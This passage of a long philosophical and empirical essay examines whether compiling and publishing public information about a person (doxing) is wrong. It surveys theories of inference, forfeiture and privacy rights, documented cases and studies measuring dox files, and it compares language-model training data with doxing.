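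Mainz compares the principle to Robert Nozick's theory of justice. Nozick argued that a distribution of goods is just, however unequal, if it arose from a just starting point through a series of just steps. Mainz likewise holds that whether an inference was legitimate depends on how Tim came by the information, not on whether Jones minds.

One objection to Nozick is that much existing property has an unjust history, and he accepted that such injustices call for redress. Mainz makes the same concession about data. Companies and governments may have obtained much of their personal information illegitimately, and the Inference Principle doesn't license inferences from it. The principle also might not protect Tom if he had deceptively drawn Smith out to learn about his kidneys. It is compatible with strict rules on collection, and Mainz deliberately takes no position on what makes collection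 legitimate. Someone who believes that moving information out of its original setting is illegitimate could accept the principle and still condemn most commercial profiling.

The parallel with Nozick shows only that legitimate steps lead to a legitimate result. Drawing the inference is one of those steps, and Rumbold and Wilson dispute whether it is legitimate. Mainz argues more convincingly that merely having a thought can't violate anyone's rights. A racist thought may lead to discrimination, which may violate someone's rights, but on the usual view the thought itself does not. Thomson similarly held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". If so, any violation must occur in finding the fact out, and every step Tom takes to do that seems innocent.

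One of the two objections Mainz answers is Rumbold and Wilson's claim that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. He cites the philosopher Lauritz Munch, who pointed out that if consent is an act of communication, people can communicate consent that they don't intend to give. Munch's point weakens Rumbold and Wilson's premise but doesn't establish the Inference Principle. Jones communicates facts about his truck, but Mainz would need a further argument to show that Jones also communicates permission to work out how he votes.

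Mainz's other reply to Rumbold and Wilson is more damaging. Suppose Tim already knows how driving a truck correlates with voting, and knows that he won't be able to stop himself from inferring how Jones votes if he learns what Jones drives. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim seems to have at least some obligation to avoid learning this. He would have to look away when Jones came home and cover his ears when Jones began to talk about the truck, even though Jones wants to tell him about it. The duty isn't defunct, because Tim can fulfil it. Rumbold and Wilson could say that it asks too much of him, but they also allow that duties to protect privacy can be somewhat burdensome, so they would have to explain why this one is too burdensome.

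The second objection is that people may contribute nothing to the information that exposes them. Facebook might infer your politics from what your friends have disclosed, even if you have no account. Mainz replies that everyone makes such inferences offline, for example by guessing someone's politics from those of their friends. If Facebook wrongs you, the wrong may lie in manipulating your vote or in having collected your name from your friends' phones without your permission, rather than in the inference itself.

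### From inferring to publishing

Doxing consists of publishing, but the Inference Principle covers only drawing inferences. It allows Tom to conclude that Smith's kidneys are failing, but does not cover posting the diagnosis online under Smith's name. Defending the doxer would require a broader principle, that anyone who legitimately holds information about someone may publish it. That principle is false, because a doctor legitimately learns her patients' diagnoses and would plainly wrong them by publishing a list.

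Mainz's arguments don't support the broader principle either. Publishing is an outward act, so whether a thought can violate rights doesn't matter here. A duty not to publish wouldn't require Tim to cover his ears in the driveway, since he could hear about the truck, draw his conclusion and keep it to himself. And even if every step up to the inference is legitimate, that doesn't make publishing it legitimate.

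This distinction resolves much of the conflict over Annabel. Brian both inferred her condition and told the newspapers, and telling them could fully explain why he seems to have wronged her. Holmes only made the inference, and even Rumbold and Wilson find it surprising that this would infringe her right. One can consistently hold that Brian did something wrong and Holmes did not. A file that somebody compiles, stores and consults but never publishes is harder to classify. It is more than a thought, but Mainz's treatment of Tim's computer suggests that compiling it can be permissible.

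Munch's "symmetry thesis", as Mainz describes it, holds that there is no good reason to treat statistical inference differently from spying with an X-ray device when both yield the same information. The comparison is fairest when the two methods are about equally reliable. Suppose a stranger could learn with 85 percent reliability that a man takes medication for HIV, either by scanning his locked cabinet or by making a prediction from his grocery purchases. If scanning the cabinet is wrong because it exposes something he chose to keep private, the prediction is just as wrong. But the prediction may not be wrong if the problem with scanning is that it interferes with his property, as Thomson would say.

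Mainz doesn't claim to have a full answer to Munch, but suggests that inferences seem less objectionable because they can start from legitimately obtained information. That explains the difference only for people who already think the method matters more than the exposure. The symmetry thesis is a serious challenge to the Inference Principle, and it bears directly on aggregation, where someone can learn a secret by combining public facts, without accessing anything its owner keeps private.

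### Losing a claim through carelessness

Thomson and her critics may be using "waiver" for two different things. Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, reserves the word for giving up a right in some voluntary way, and calls it forfeiture when someone loses a right through careless conduct, whatever they intended. Rumbold and Wilson could then be right that nobody waives a right by accident, and Thomson could still be right that people lose rights that way. For Hanin, a person forfeits a privacy right through negligence when three conditions hold:

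1. She should have been aware that her conduct created a somewhat substantial risk to her privacy.
2. She failed to take reasonable precautions.
3. Requiring others to act as if she still had the right would unduly burden them.

If a person knew of the risk and disregarded it, she forfeits her claim recklessly rather than negligently, but the other conditions are the same. The third condition keeps forfeiture from punishing imprudence, since people may generally take risks with their own interests. But a couple who shout at each other beside an open window leave passersby to guess whether they mind being overheard, and perhaps to cover their ears or change their route, when the couple could have closed the window. Hanin agrees with Thomson that this couple has lost its claim, while a couple arguing quietly behind closed windows keeps its claim against a neighbor who uses an amplifying device.

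Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on how predictable the risk is, how much trouble and expense it would take to avoid, and whether there was a reasonable private alternative. Hanin considers a household whose only electricity supplier sells detailed usage data that could reveal intimate habits. The household knows this but doesn't forfeit its claim by signing up, because people can't reasonably live without electricity. The same reasoning would protect a homeowner whose address appears in a register she can't opt out of. The sensitivity of the information can also count somewhat against forfeiture, but only if the person was no more than moderately negligent.

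Hanin's theory protects Annabel less than Rumbold and Wilson's does. It was foreseeable that DNA posted under her name would reveal medical facts, and Hanin thinks she forfeits her claim as long as others face some real burden or risk of error. But Hanin believes people can keep rights over unpredictable and sensitive inferences from their public posts, and broadly agrees with the criticism of Samaritans Radar. For example, one study found that a user's choice of Instagram filter could predict signs of depression, which few users would foresee.

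Hanin also finds Rumbold and Wilson too lenient toward people who make innocent mistakes. They discuss a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair uncovered, which reaches an English villager who doesn't know that she would object to his sharing it. Rumbold and Wilson would say that he doesn't violate her right by sharing it. Hanin objects that this rule systematically disadvantages people with unusual customs, because strangers will guess their wishes from what most people want. The villager isn't to blame, but he may still have violated her right and owe her an apology.

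Doxers usually can't appeal to forfeiture, even though many of their victims could have posted less, because Hanin's third condition usually fails. That condition depends on others not knowing what the person wants, or on the trouble of respecting it. Hanin grants that if someone sends you an email by mistake and phones to ask you not to open it, you probably can't claim that she has forfeited her privacy. Similarly, a doxer who publishes an address to frighten someone knows that she wouldn't want it published, and he could refrain with almost no effort. Hanin adds that even when someone has forfeited her privacy, there can be limits on what others do with the information, including duties not to cause gratuitous distress by spreading it.

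### Whether there is a right to lose

Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, argue that people have no moral right to privacy to waive or forfeit. They define such a right as a right that others not acquire true beliefs about us that we reserve for ourselves and a chosen few. They argue that rights govern what people do, whereas acquiring a belief is something that happens to a person. For example, anyone who looks at a street will come to know what is in it. Looking, breaking in, blackmailing and threatening are actions, so people can have rights against certain ways of finding out facts and certain uses of them.

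Persson and Savulescu discuss a passerby who comes across a person lying naked in the street. They argue that the first glance violates no right. Continuing to stare may be wrong because it takes advantage of the person and may humiliate them, but not because the passerby has gathered more information. In their view, the amount of information is irrelevant to whether anyone has violated a right. If they are correct, someone who compiles public facts about a person doesn't violate a right simply by coming to know a great deal about them.

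They also argue that an omniscient and morally perfect God would know everything about everyone and violate no rights, which would be impossible if people had a right to privacy. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, replies that the right might hold only between humans. And if God could choose not to know something, a morally perfect God would do so whenever knowing it would violate a right. The example then shows at most that other considerations can override the right, as they can override many rights.

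The argument about action is stronger, but it depends on how Persson and Savulescu define the right to privacy. Rumbold and Wilson borrow a different account from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, on which the right protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to others. Someone can violate that right by acting, for instance by publishing what we chose to tell only a few people. Persson and Savulescu could condemn the same act as a wrongful use of information, so the two accounts may differ over doxing mainly in what they call the wrong. The difference matters more in the case of someone with X-ray vision, who could learn what is in every house by glancing at it from the street. Persson and Savulescu hold that such a person would not violate anyone's rights over their body or property. Anyone who still thinks the residents have a complaint is closer to Munch's view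 that exposure matters however it comes about.

### One page about a stranger

Suppose a man finds a stranger's address in a property register and her workplace on her employer's website. He then works out her daily routine from the times and places in her public posts, though she never realized they revealed one. He puts all three on one page under her name.

| View | Finding and combining the facts | Publishing the page |
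|---|---|---|
| Parent | No loss of privacy over the address, which is documented; possibly some over the routine, which is not | Spreads undocumented knowledge of the routine |
| Thomson | Violates no right, since she let others see the posts | Wrong only if it is one of the uses she has a right against |
| Nissenbaum | Wrong if it breaks the norms under which she shared the facts | Wrong for the same reason, and exposes her further |
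| Rumbold and Wilson | Working out the routine infringes her right if he has reason to think she wanted it private | Infringes it again |
| Mainz | Permissible if he obtained the facts legitimately | The Inference Principle gives no answer |
| Munch | Working out the routine can be as bad as spying on her to learn it | The thesis concerns finding out, not publishing |
| Hanin | Depends on whether she should have foreseen the risk and could easily have avoided it | Hard to excuse by her carelessness if he knows that she would object |
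| Persson and Savulescu | Knowing violates no right; his methods might | Wrong if it is a wrongful use, such as a threat |

None of these views gives him general permission to publish. They differ mostly on what he does before publishing, and most sharply on the routine, the only fact he had to infer.

The case is harder if she announced her routine herself, say by posting a weekly schedule of the classes she teaches. Because she published it on purpose and the man inferred nothing, Rumbold and Wilson's theory no longer protects it. If she also published her address and workplace, the page tells readers only what she had already told them. She could still complain, following Nissenbaum, that she shared the schedule with prospective students, not with people looking for her house. She could also complain that he has put her in danger. That complaint is about what he did with the facts, so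 it doesn't require her to have kept any claim over them.

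## Documented cases and measurements of doxing

Someone who publishes a stranger's address, workplace and routine together may endanger her, whether or not she still has a privacy claim over those facts. The best-known evidence of this danger comes from a few campaigns and violent crimes in which the information was at least partly public. It is often hard to tell how much combining the facts contributed to the harm, because an attacker who knows where someone lives needs little other information.

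### Addresses and violence

In 1989 a stalker murdered Rebecca Schaeffer, an American television actress. He had hired a private investigator, who got her home address from a state motor vehicle department, according to 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook*. Congress responded in 1994 with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the release of driver records.

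Schaeffer's name and face were famous, and her address was in a government file that an investigator could consult. The address endangered her only when it was connected to her, since every house has an address and one attached to nobody is harmless. Until then, the difficulty of making that connection had protected her. Nobody published anything, so this was not doxing by Douglas's definition, but it shows that joining two facts can enable a murder even if only the killer sees them together.

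The Nuremberg Files, a website that opened in 1997, listed the names and personal details of American doctors who performed abortions, along with details of their families. Douglas points out that some of this information, particularly the addresses of clinics, was already public. He considers the site targeting doxing partly because it included extra details about the doctors and their families, and partly because it presented everything in a way that promoted harassment. The operators struck out the names of doctors whom attackers had killed and grayed out the names of the wounded.

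In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled six to five, in *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, that the Nuremberg Files website and a set of "wanted"-style posters were true threats against the doctors who had sued. Similar posters had preceded earlier murders, so the majority thought the doctors had good reason to be afraid. The ruling therefore depended on what the compilation communicated rather than whether its contents were public. A clinic's address helps patients when it appears in a telephone directory, but frightens the people who work there when it appears on a list with the dead crossed out, even if no attacker ever uses it.

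The Minnesota attacks of June 14, 2025 are the most recent of these cases and the one where people-search sites figure most prominently. Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, shot state senator John Hoffman and his wife at their home. He then killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband at their home. He also stopped at the homes of two other lawmakers that night, according to AP's *Man pleads guilty to killing a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* (2026). In July 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years, according to WTOP News' *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026).

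Investigators found notebooks in his car with the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, and Hortman's home address beside her name. One notebook also contained a list of people-search sites, which gather property records, social media posts and other material into profiles that almost anyone can look up. Accounts of what he did with these sites differ:

- An FBI agent's affidavit, quoted by the cybersecurity news outlet The Record, describes his preparations as including "identifying several websites" that let users search for personal information.
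- The Star Tribune's *‘Stuff of nightmares’*, reporting on the criminal complaint, has him using several websites to search for legislators' addresses.
- A blog post, Legal Insurrection's *Boelter Pleads Guilty in Minnesota Lawmaker Killings* (2026), attributes to prosecutors the statement that he used people-search sites to locate the lawmakers' homes.
- The press release on his guilty plea, the Justice Department's *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*, mentions the internet and GPS navigation among the means he used but not people-search sites.

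404 Media cautions that Boelter's list of websites doesn't necessarily mean he found any address through them. Citing the New York Times, it adds that Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's was on his official legislative page. An expert on data brokers, whose firm sells digital protection to executives, told The Record that the evidence that Boelter had used them was "overwhelming". Even if the expert is right, Boelter could have found both addresses without a broker.

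A commercial compilation may therefore have added nothing in the case of the two families Boelter shot, though it could have mattered more for officials who didn't publish their addresses. Boelter certainly made his own compilation. AP reports that he admitted spending months identifying officials to target. His notebooks contained dozens of names, often with addresses, which would have made it easier to plan visits to four homes in one night. After the attacks, Senator Ron Wyden said that Congress needed no more proof that people were being killed because of data for sale. The case is good evidence that a public home address can be deadly, but much weaker evidence against data brokers, because regulating them would have left both families' addresses online.

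Doxing can also frighten people when the attacker never comes to their home. Douglas retells an incident in which someone received a pizza they hadn't ordered, under the name of an accused murderer they knew of. The pizza was harmless, but the recipient learned from it that a hostile stranger had their address. In "swatting", a hoaxer reports a violent emergency at the victim's home so that armed police will storm it. Both tactics require only an address and a reason to target that person.

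Cases like these show that such harm happens and sometimes how, but not how common it is, because people hear about a compiled address mainly when something terrible follows. If thousands of other people used the same sites in the same month without hurting anyone, no newspaper would have reported it.

### When an exposure may be justified

In several well-known cases people disagree about whether the doxer did anything wrong. Douglas proposes a test for them based on the public interest. He takes from the philosopher Sissela Bok the idea that the public has a legitimate interest in matters that might affect its welfare, but that information which merely satisfies curiosity must give way to the privacy of the people concerned. Unmasking or discrediting someone is then permissible only under these conditions:

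1. It exposes wrongdoing, such as a deception, that affects the public's welfare.
2. It reveals only what is needed to establish that wrongdoing.
3. The benefit to the public outweighs the harm that the person will foreseeably suffer.

Whoever wants to publish bears the burden of proof. Revealing where someone lives cannot be justified, because it deliberately increases the risk of physical harm. Doxing meant to intimidate cannot be justified either, whatever the target has done.

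Under this test, there was little reason to reveal that Charles Dodgson was Lewis Carroll, because the pen name deceived nobody in a way that mattered. An author who invents a harrowing life story to sell a memoir has a weaker claim to a pseudonym. Douglas thinks it is clearly justified to expose pharmaceutical companies that design and run studies and then publish them under the names of apparently independent researchers, because doctors rely on those studies to choose treatments.

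In 2014 Newsweek named a man as "Satoshi Nakamoto", the pseudonymous inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin. The man has consistently denied it. Douglas considers the identification unjustified. He thinks the pseudonym is unlikely to conceal anything malicious, because anyone can inspect Bitcoin's theory and source code, though the inventor's name would be historically interesting and a hidden creator might arouse suspicion about the currency's purpose. He also uses the case to show that inaccurate doxing can do harm. The man lost his obscurity through no fault of his own, and documentary evidence makes a false identification harder to dismiss than a rumor.

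Douglas finds it harder to judge the unmasking of Violentacrez, a moderator on the discussion site Reddit who ran forums devoted to voyeuristic photographs of women and pictures of underage girls. In 2012 the blog Gawker published his legal name, and he lost his job. Douglas argues that some of the forums amounted to hate speech, which the public has an interest in resisting, and that unmasking him made him accountable for it. But he worries that private punishment can turn into vigilantism, and that people could use the same reasoning to unmask anyone with unpopular opinions. Reddit could also have removed the forums, which would have been less harmful. Douglas reaches no firm verdict, but suggests that in such difficult cases people who unmask others should at least do so under their own names, as the journalists did here.

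The Violentacrez case is also one of the purest examples of harm from combining information. As Douglas notes, every post that disgraced him was already public, and the people around him knew his legal name. Gawker revealed only the link between the two, and he lost his job as a result. If revealing the link served the public interest, then Gawker did not wrong him, even though it harmed him.

GamerGate, a harassment campaign that began in 2014 against women in the video game industry, fails Douglas's test at every point. It started when a game developer's former boyfriend posted an account of their relationship. Others then released her personal details, and prolonged harassment followed. Participants claimed to be exposing corruption, because one of the men in the account was a games journalist. But he had mentioned her game only in passing and never reviewed it, so there was no corrupt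 review to expose, and proving one would not have required her personal details.

In *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, Douglas later gave a fuller defense of unmasking people who promote hatred. He adapted two criteria from the legal scholar Kelly Hine's work on vigilantism. First, the unmasking must serve a legitimate social need, meaning a cause that the activist could in principle justify to people in the same community who have other perspectives. Second, it must stay within socially tolerable bounds, which means that it causes no physical harm and that any disruption is temporary and affects only those responsible. Douglas still rules out publishing anyone's location, and says that whoever misidentifies an innocent person is responsible for correcting the mistake.

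Douglas also wants the shaming to be reintegrative, a term from the criminologist John Braithwaite for shaming that ends in forgiveness once the offender accepts that the act was wrong. His best example is Zlovenija, a Slovenian page that reposted racist Facebook comments about migrants with the commenters' names. The anonymous activists who ran it deleted a post if the commenter apologized. The comments and names had already appeared on Facebook, so the page mainly changed who saw them and what they appeared alongside.

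Zlovenija also illustrates the main difficulty with this defense. Posters of the comments began to appear on the streets of Ljubljana, and the activists took the material down, partly because they feared they were losing control of it. Douglas divides this kind of doxing into discovering the information, releasing it and the audience's response, and he concedes that the doxer doesn't control the response. A doxer who promises to forgive the people exposed can't make strangers forgive them or delete their copies. Doxing can also expose the wrong people. The hacker collective Anonymous released about 350 names of alleged Ku Klux Klan members, but a separate list, which falsely appeared to come from the same campaign, had already accused several senators and mayors. After a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, people trying to name participants from photographs identified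 some who hadn't been there.

Douglas denies that far-right groups may dox anti-fascist protesters in the same way, because their cause assumes that some people are inferior, and no society committed to equality could accept that as a legitimate need. His argument gives the right answer in his examples, but it makes the justification for doxing depend on a judgment about the cause, and most doxers believe in their own cause.

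A dispute over American immigration agents in 2025 and 2026 was harder to settle this way because the public disagreed about the cause. Many agents covered their faces while making arrests, which the Department of Homeland Security defended as protection against doxing. Activists posted agents' names and photographs online, arguing that people who use force on the government's behalf shouldn't be anonymous. Douglas's test could justify naming an agent who has used unlawful force, since that exposes wrongdoing, but a list of everyone who works for the agency exposes no particular wrong. Defenders of such a list would have to argue that officers making arrests have no claim to anonymity, so naming them needs no special justification.

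Neither argument supports publishing an agent's home address. But a name makes an address much easier to find, as Douglas concedes about the people named after Charlottesville, so agents can fear being named even if activists don't post their addresses. Much of the conflict arises because the name that lets people hold an agent accountable also helps them find the agent's home. A visible badge number would separate these two uses. Marx would call it a traceable pseudonym, and if only the agency and the courts could trace it to a name, a person with a complaint could identify the officer without helping strangers find the officer's home.

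### Counting dox files

Cases that reach the news are a poor guide to ordinary doxing. Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues made the first large-scale count in *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017). They collected every text file posted to Pastebin, a site for sharing text anonymously, over six weeks in the summer of 2016. Over seven weeks that winter, they collected files from Pastebin and from two forums each on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, bringing the total to 1,737,887. They trained a program on 749 known doxes and 4,220 other files to recognize doxes by their words. It classified 5,530 of the collected files, or 0.3 percent, as doxes, of which about 1,000 were duplicates or repeated attacks on the same person.

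On a held-out test set, the program had a precision of 0.81 (81 percent of the files it flagged were doxes) and a recall of 0.89 (it found 89 percent of the doxes in the set). If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 4,480 of the 5,530 files it flagged were real doxes, and it missed about 550 more.

The program's accuracy on the test set may not have held for the full collection. Doxes made up 258 of the 3,804 test files, or nearly 7 percent, but the program flagged only 0.3 percent of the full collection, so doxes were probably far rarer there. False alarms matter much more when doxes are rare. The program wrongly flagged about 54 of the 3,546 ordinary test files, or 1.5 percent. At that rate it would have raised some 26,000 false alarms in the full collection, nearly five times the number of files it flagged in total. Its false alarm rate must have been lower there, but the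 test doesn't measure how much lower.

The team also read 464 of the flagged files, chosen at random, and recorded what was in them.

| Kind of information | Files containing it | Share of the 464 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 422 | 91% |
| Phone number | 284 | 61% |
| Email address | 249 | 54% |
| Details about family members | 235 | 51% |
| IP address | 187 | 40% |
| Date of birth | 155 | 33% |
| Password | 40 | 9% |
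| Credit card number | 20 | 4% |
| Social Security number | 10 | 2% |

Few ordinary files contain somebody's address, so the top row suggests that most of the flagged files were genuine doxes, unless the team removed false positives before counting. The information also seems to have been fairly accurate. Snyder and colleagues compared the IP address's location with the postal address in 36 files that gave both, and the two were in the same state, province or region in 32 of them. After a month, 13 percent of the doxes were no longer on Pastebin, compared with 4 percent of other files, probably because people had reported the doxes as abusive.

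The victims differed greatly from the people in the famous cases. Their average age was about 22, the youngest was 10, and 82 percent were male. Of the 464 victims, the team identified 53 as gamers, 17 as hackers and 5 as celebrities. The doxer's motive was apparent in 132 files. In 68 of these, the doxer claimed to be punishing a wrong done to somebody else, such as a scam. Another 52 were revenge for a wrong done to the doxer, and 5 were political. Most of the doxing on these sites seems to have come from quarrels between young men who knew each other online.

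This partly reflects where the team looked. Douglas cites 139 British reports from early 2015 of intimate images posted without consent. About 80 percent involved images of women. A count of posts on anonymous message boards describes the users of those boards and their enemies, so it can't be used to estimate the proportion of the population that has been doxed. That would require surveying a representative sample.

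The study didn't record where any item came from, which is its main limitation as evidence for the wider claim about public information. An address may have come from a property record, and a relative's name from an open Facebook page. Snyder and colleagues suspect that doxers used Facebook and Google+ as sources because those sites displayed more personal details than others. But passwords and credit card numbers are secret, so the harm from a stolen password doesn't come from combining public facts.

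Passwords, card numbers, Social Security numbers and other financial information appear a total of 111 times in the 464 files, so at least 353 files, or 76 percent, contained none of them. This suggests that most doxes lacked the secrets most useful to a thief and consisted largely of ways to identify and reach a person. Those details weren't necessarily public, since a doxer can also get a phone number or an IP address from a data breach or a former friend.

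### How victims changed their accounts

To find out whether doxing affected people, the team monitored the social media accounts named in the files. They checked each account when the dox appeared, again after one, two, three and seven days, and then weekly, noting whether it was public, private or closed. For comparison with people who had not been doxed, they drew 13,392 Instagram accounts at random, which they could do because Instagram numbered its accounts in order of creation.

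| Accounts | Number followed | Became more private or closed | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, random sample | 13,392 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Instagram, doxed, summer 2016 | 87 | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| Instagram, doxed, winter 2016–17 | 141 | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Facebook, doxed, summer 2016 | 191 | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| Facebook, doxed, winter 2016–17 | 361 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Twitter, doxed, both periods | 305 | 6.9% | 10.5% |
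| YouTube, doxed, both periods | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The difference between doxed and random Instagram accounts is very large, but the comparison exaggerates it. Many random accounts probably belonged to people who had stopped using them and so had no reason to change their settings. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge this but decided against comparing only active accounts, partly because many of the doxed accounts also showed little activity. People who get doxed may also have been in feuds that would have led some of them to lock their accounts anyway.

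The timing is better evidence that the dox caused the change. Over two weeks of observation, 91 percent of the moves toward privacy came in the first seven days, and 36 percent within 24 hours. If the changes were unrelated to the dox, only about half would have come in the first week. A feud that peaked just as the dox appeared could produce a similar pattern, but a natural reading is that people were hurrying to protect themselves. Losing touch with friends and followers is itself a harm, though a smaller one than a visit from a stalker.

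Some accounts became more public instead, which is harder to explain. The team suggested that attackers had taken over some of them, and found two that someone had clearly broken into and defaced. Others may have belonged to people who had locked their accounts when the same dox was posted earlier and were now reopening them.

Between the two periods, Instagram introduced filters for abusive comments, and Facebook changed its ranking of posts in a way that probably hid some abuse. The team credits these changes with the sharp fall in the number of victims who made their accounts more private. That is plausible, since Twitter accounts changed at about the same rate in both periods. But only the second period included doxes from 4chan and 8chan, so the victims may have differed. The Instagram figures are also small, with about 15 accounts becoming more private in the summer and 8 in the winter.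 If the explanation is right, a dox does less damage when strangers have more difficulty reaching the victim, even though the same facts remain online.

The researchers had to consider whether they were themselves compiling information about victims. They began the project believing that analyzing public files was not research on human subjects. Their university's ethics board decided that it was, so they applied for approval and started again. The board later let them use the data they had already collected, on condition that they disclose this. The decision was about research oversight, not whether combining public data is harmful, but the researchers still had to protect the people in the files even though the files were public.

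The researchers recorded whether a file contained a ZIP code but not the code itself, so that their database wouldn't become a new source for doxers. They also decided not to check the doxes against other public records. This would have been the best test of accuracy, but it required combining the records, which "would have amounted to continuing the work of the doxers".

### Harm expected from data that isn't private

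In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) surveyed 400 American college and university students about the harms they would expect from AI systems that infer personal characteristics, for instance from images found online, and use them to make decisions. Each participant saw one scenario. Half of the scenarios were about predicting which students would drop out of a course, and half were about choosing job candidates. Participants considered six kinds of data, including demographics, personality and disability, and rated 14 possible harms on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement that the harm could result) to 2 (strong agreement).

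Participants often expected harm from data that they did not consider especially private. When the system used demographic information to predict dropping out, women gave stereotyping an average rating of 1.26, but gave only 0.55 to the statement about invasion of privacy, which concerned whether the data itself was private. Men's ratings were 0.87 and 0.15. For creativity and problem-solving ability in the same setting, men on average disagreed that the information was private (−0.30) but mildly agreed that using it could produce inaccurate decisions (0.28). The exceptions were emotional states and disabilities, which participants tended to regard as both private and risky to use.

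This fits the premise that information can harm someone without being secret. Most people's age and sex are obvious to anyone who meets them, and an employer can still discriminate on the basis of either. Participants also expected the use of motivation and problem-solving ability to be harmful in education but not in hiring, perhaps because employers have an obvious reason to care about both. Contextual integrity would predict this difference because it judges the same information differently in different settings, although Gajavalli and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to that theory, which they think handles inferred information poorly.

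The survey is weaker evidence of how large the harms are. It asked participants whether particular harms *can* happen, which is easy to agree with, and didn't ask them to think of harms themselves. The researchers also found that the 14 ratings were correlated, and concluded that they all measure one thing, privacy harm. The ratings may equally measure how much someone distrusts automated decisions. Grouping inaccurate decisions, stress and harassment together as privacy harm is also open to Angel and Calo's objection that the category has become too loose to identify what is wrong in each case.

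No one in the survey described having been doxed. The students were judging decisions about courses and jobs, in which a machine infers something about a person and an institution acts on it. No hostile stranger was involved, and nothing was published. These situations are therefore closer to the ones Solove describes, in which lenders and employers consult a file that its subject may never see, than to that of the doctors listed on the Nuremberg Files. Samaritans and the executives behind the Lotus CD-ROM defended their products on the grounds that the information was already public. The students' answers show that many people don't see that as a reason to think its use is harmless.

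## How far collecting training data resembles doxing

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues compare doxing to what a language model reveals to its users. In their example, a user asks for the address and phone number of a named Facebook employee, and the model gives her home address. They state that the paper covers the risks of operating language models, not of training them. Their comparison therefore doesn't support the broader claim that copying web pages for training is itself like doxing.

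Their main real example is Lee Luda, a chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Its developer, ScatterLab, had trained it on conversations collected from users without their consent. The incident shows that a model can leak its training data, but it isn't evidence about public facts because the conversations were private.

### What critics of collection object to

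Critics of data collection itself usually appeal to consent. Mireshghallah and Li write that people never consented to the use of "public" training data for AI. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives the example of someone who puts contact details on a research paper so that readers can ask about the paper. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds that people sometimes post text in order to violate someone else's privacy. A crawler that finds a dox will copy it along with everything else.

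Brown and colleagues doubt that individuals could give informed consent even if developers asked, because researchers were still working out the risks and much of what the web reveals about a person is in other people's writing. In one example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob passes the news on. Deleting every message Alice wrote would leave Bob's messages about her in the data.

Evidence about consent often concerns website owners and copyright holders rather than the people the data describes. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee and Hong, 2025) examined copyright notices, watermarks, terms of service and robots.txt files connected with DataComp's image-text pairs, and found that AI data collection does not entirely respect them. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners, recruited largely through mailing lists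 and social media. Ninety percent of the public and 64 percent of the practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent. But a site owner who welcomes crawlers can't consent for the people named on the site. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) is more relevant to those people because it tells developers to ask whether the people in the data know that it is on the website.

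All of these objections could be right even if training were nothing like doxing. For example, a company that copies one harmless page against its author's wishes ignores consent, even though it hasn't combined any personal information.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!*, help to separate the complaints. They sorted 321 privacy incidents involving AI into categories adapted from Solove's taxonomy. An incident could fall into several. Four of the categories bear on the comparison with doxing:

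| Category | Incidents | One of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion: people get no notice of how their data is used, or control over it | 149 | An artist found her medical photographs in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models |
| Aggregation: combining data about a person to infer something the data doesn't state | 49 | A company scanned babysitters' social media posts to predict drug abuse or bullying |
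| Secondary use: using data for a new purpose without consent | 39 | Companies allegedly used face images released for fairness research to improve commercial products |
| Increased accessibility: making sensitive information easier to reach | 23 | Researchers published a dataset of OkCupid profiles |

The aggregation cases Lee and colleagues describe involve systems that draw a conclusion about somebody, such as a babysitter or someone the police consider dangerous. Gathering text to train a general model fits the categories of exclusion and secondary use much better. The counts don't show how common each problem is, because the incidents came from a database that journalism professionals curate from what people noticed and reported. Lee and colleagues also judged that AI had made no meaningful difference in 76 of the 149 exclusion incidents, where the fault was that a company had processed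 data covertly.

### Two compilations without a target

In two well-known cases, researchers compiled personal information about a whole group of people without singling anyone out or wishing them harm.

The first was "Tastes, Ties, and Time", which Zimmer (2010) examined in *But the data is already public*. In March 2006, sociologists from Harvard and UCLA downloaded the Facebook profiles of a first-year class at a college they didn't name. Of the 1,640 students, 97.4 percent had a profile. The team added the students' housing records and repeated the download every year. Facebook, the college and its ethics board had approved, but nobody told the students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Harvard Researchers Accused of Breaching Students' Privacy*, the lead investigator, Jason Kaufman, thought telling them risked "frightening people unnecessarily".

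The sociologists began releasing the data to other researchers in September 2008, as their government grant required. They removed names, withheld the students' favorite books, music and films, which they called a "cultural fingerprint", and made each recipient promise not to identify anyone. Within days, Zimmer identified the college without opening the data. He used the freely available codebook and the team's public remarks to narrow more than 2,000 institutions to seven private, coeducational New England colleges of about the right size. Of these, only Harvard offered the particular majors listed in the codebook.

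Naming the college made the students much easier to identify, because it cut the number of people who might fit a description from millions to 1,640. The codebook listed one student who identified as Albanian and three from Utah. A Chronicle reporter quickly traced one of the three through a Facebook group for the class. The student wasn't worried about her own data, since she posted nothing she would mind an employer seeing, but she thought the researchers should have told the class.

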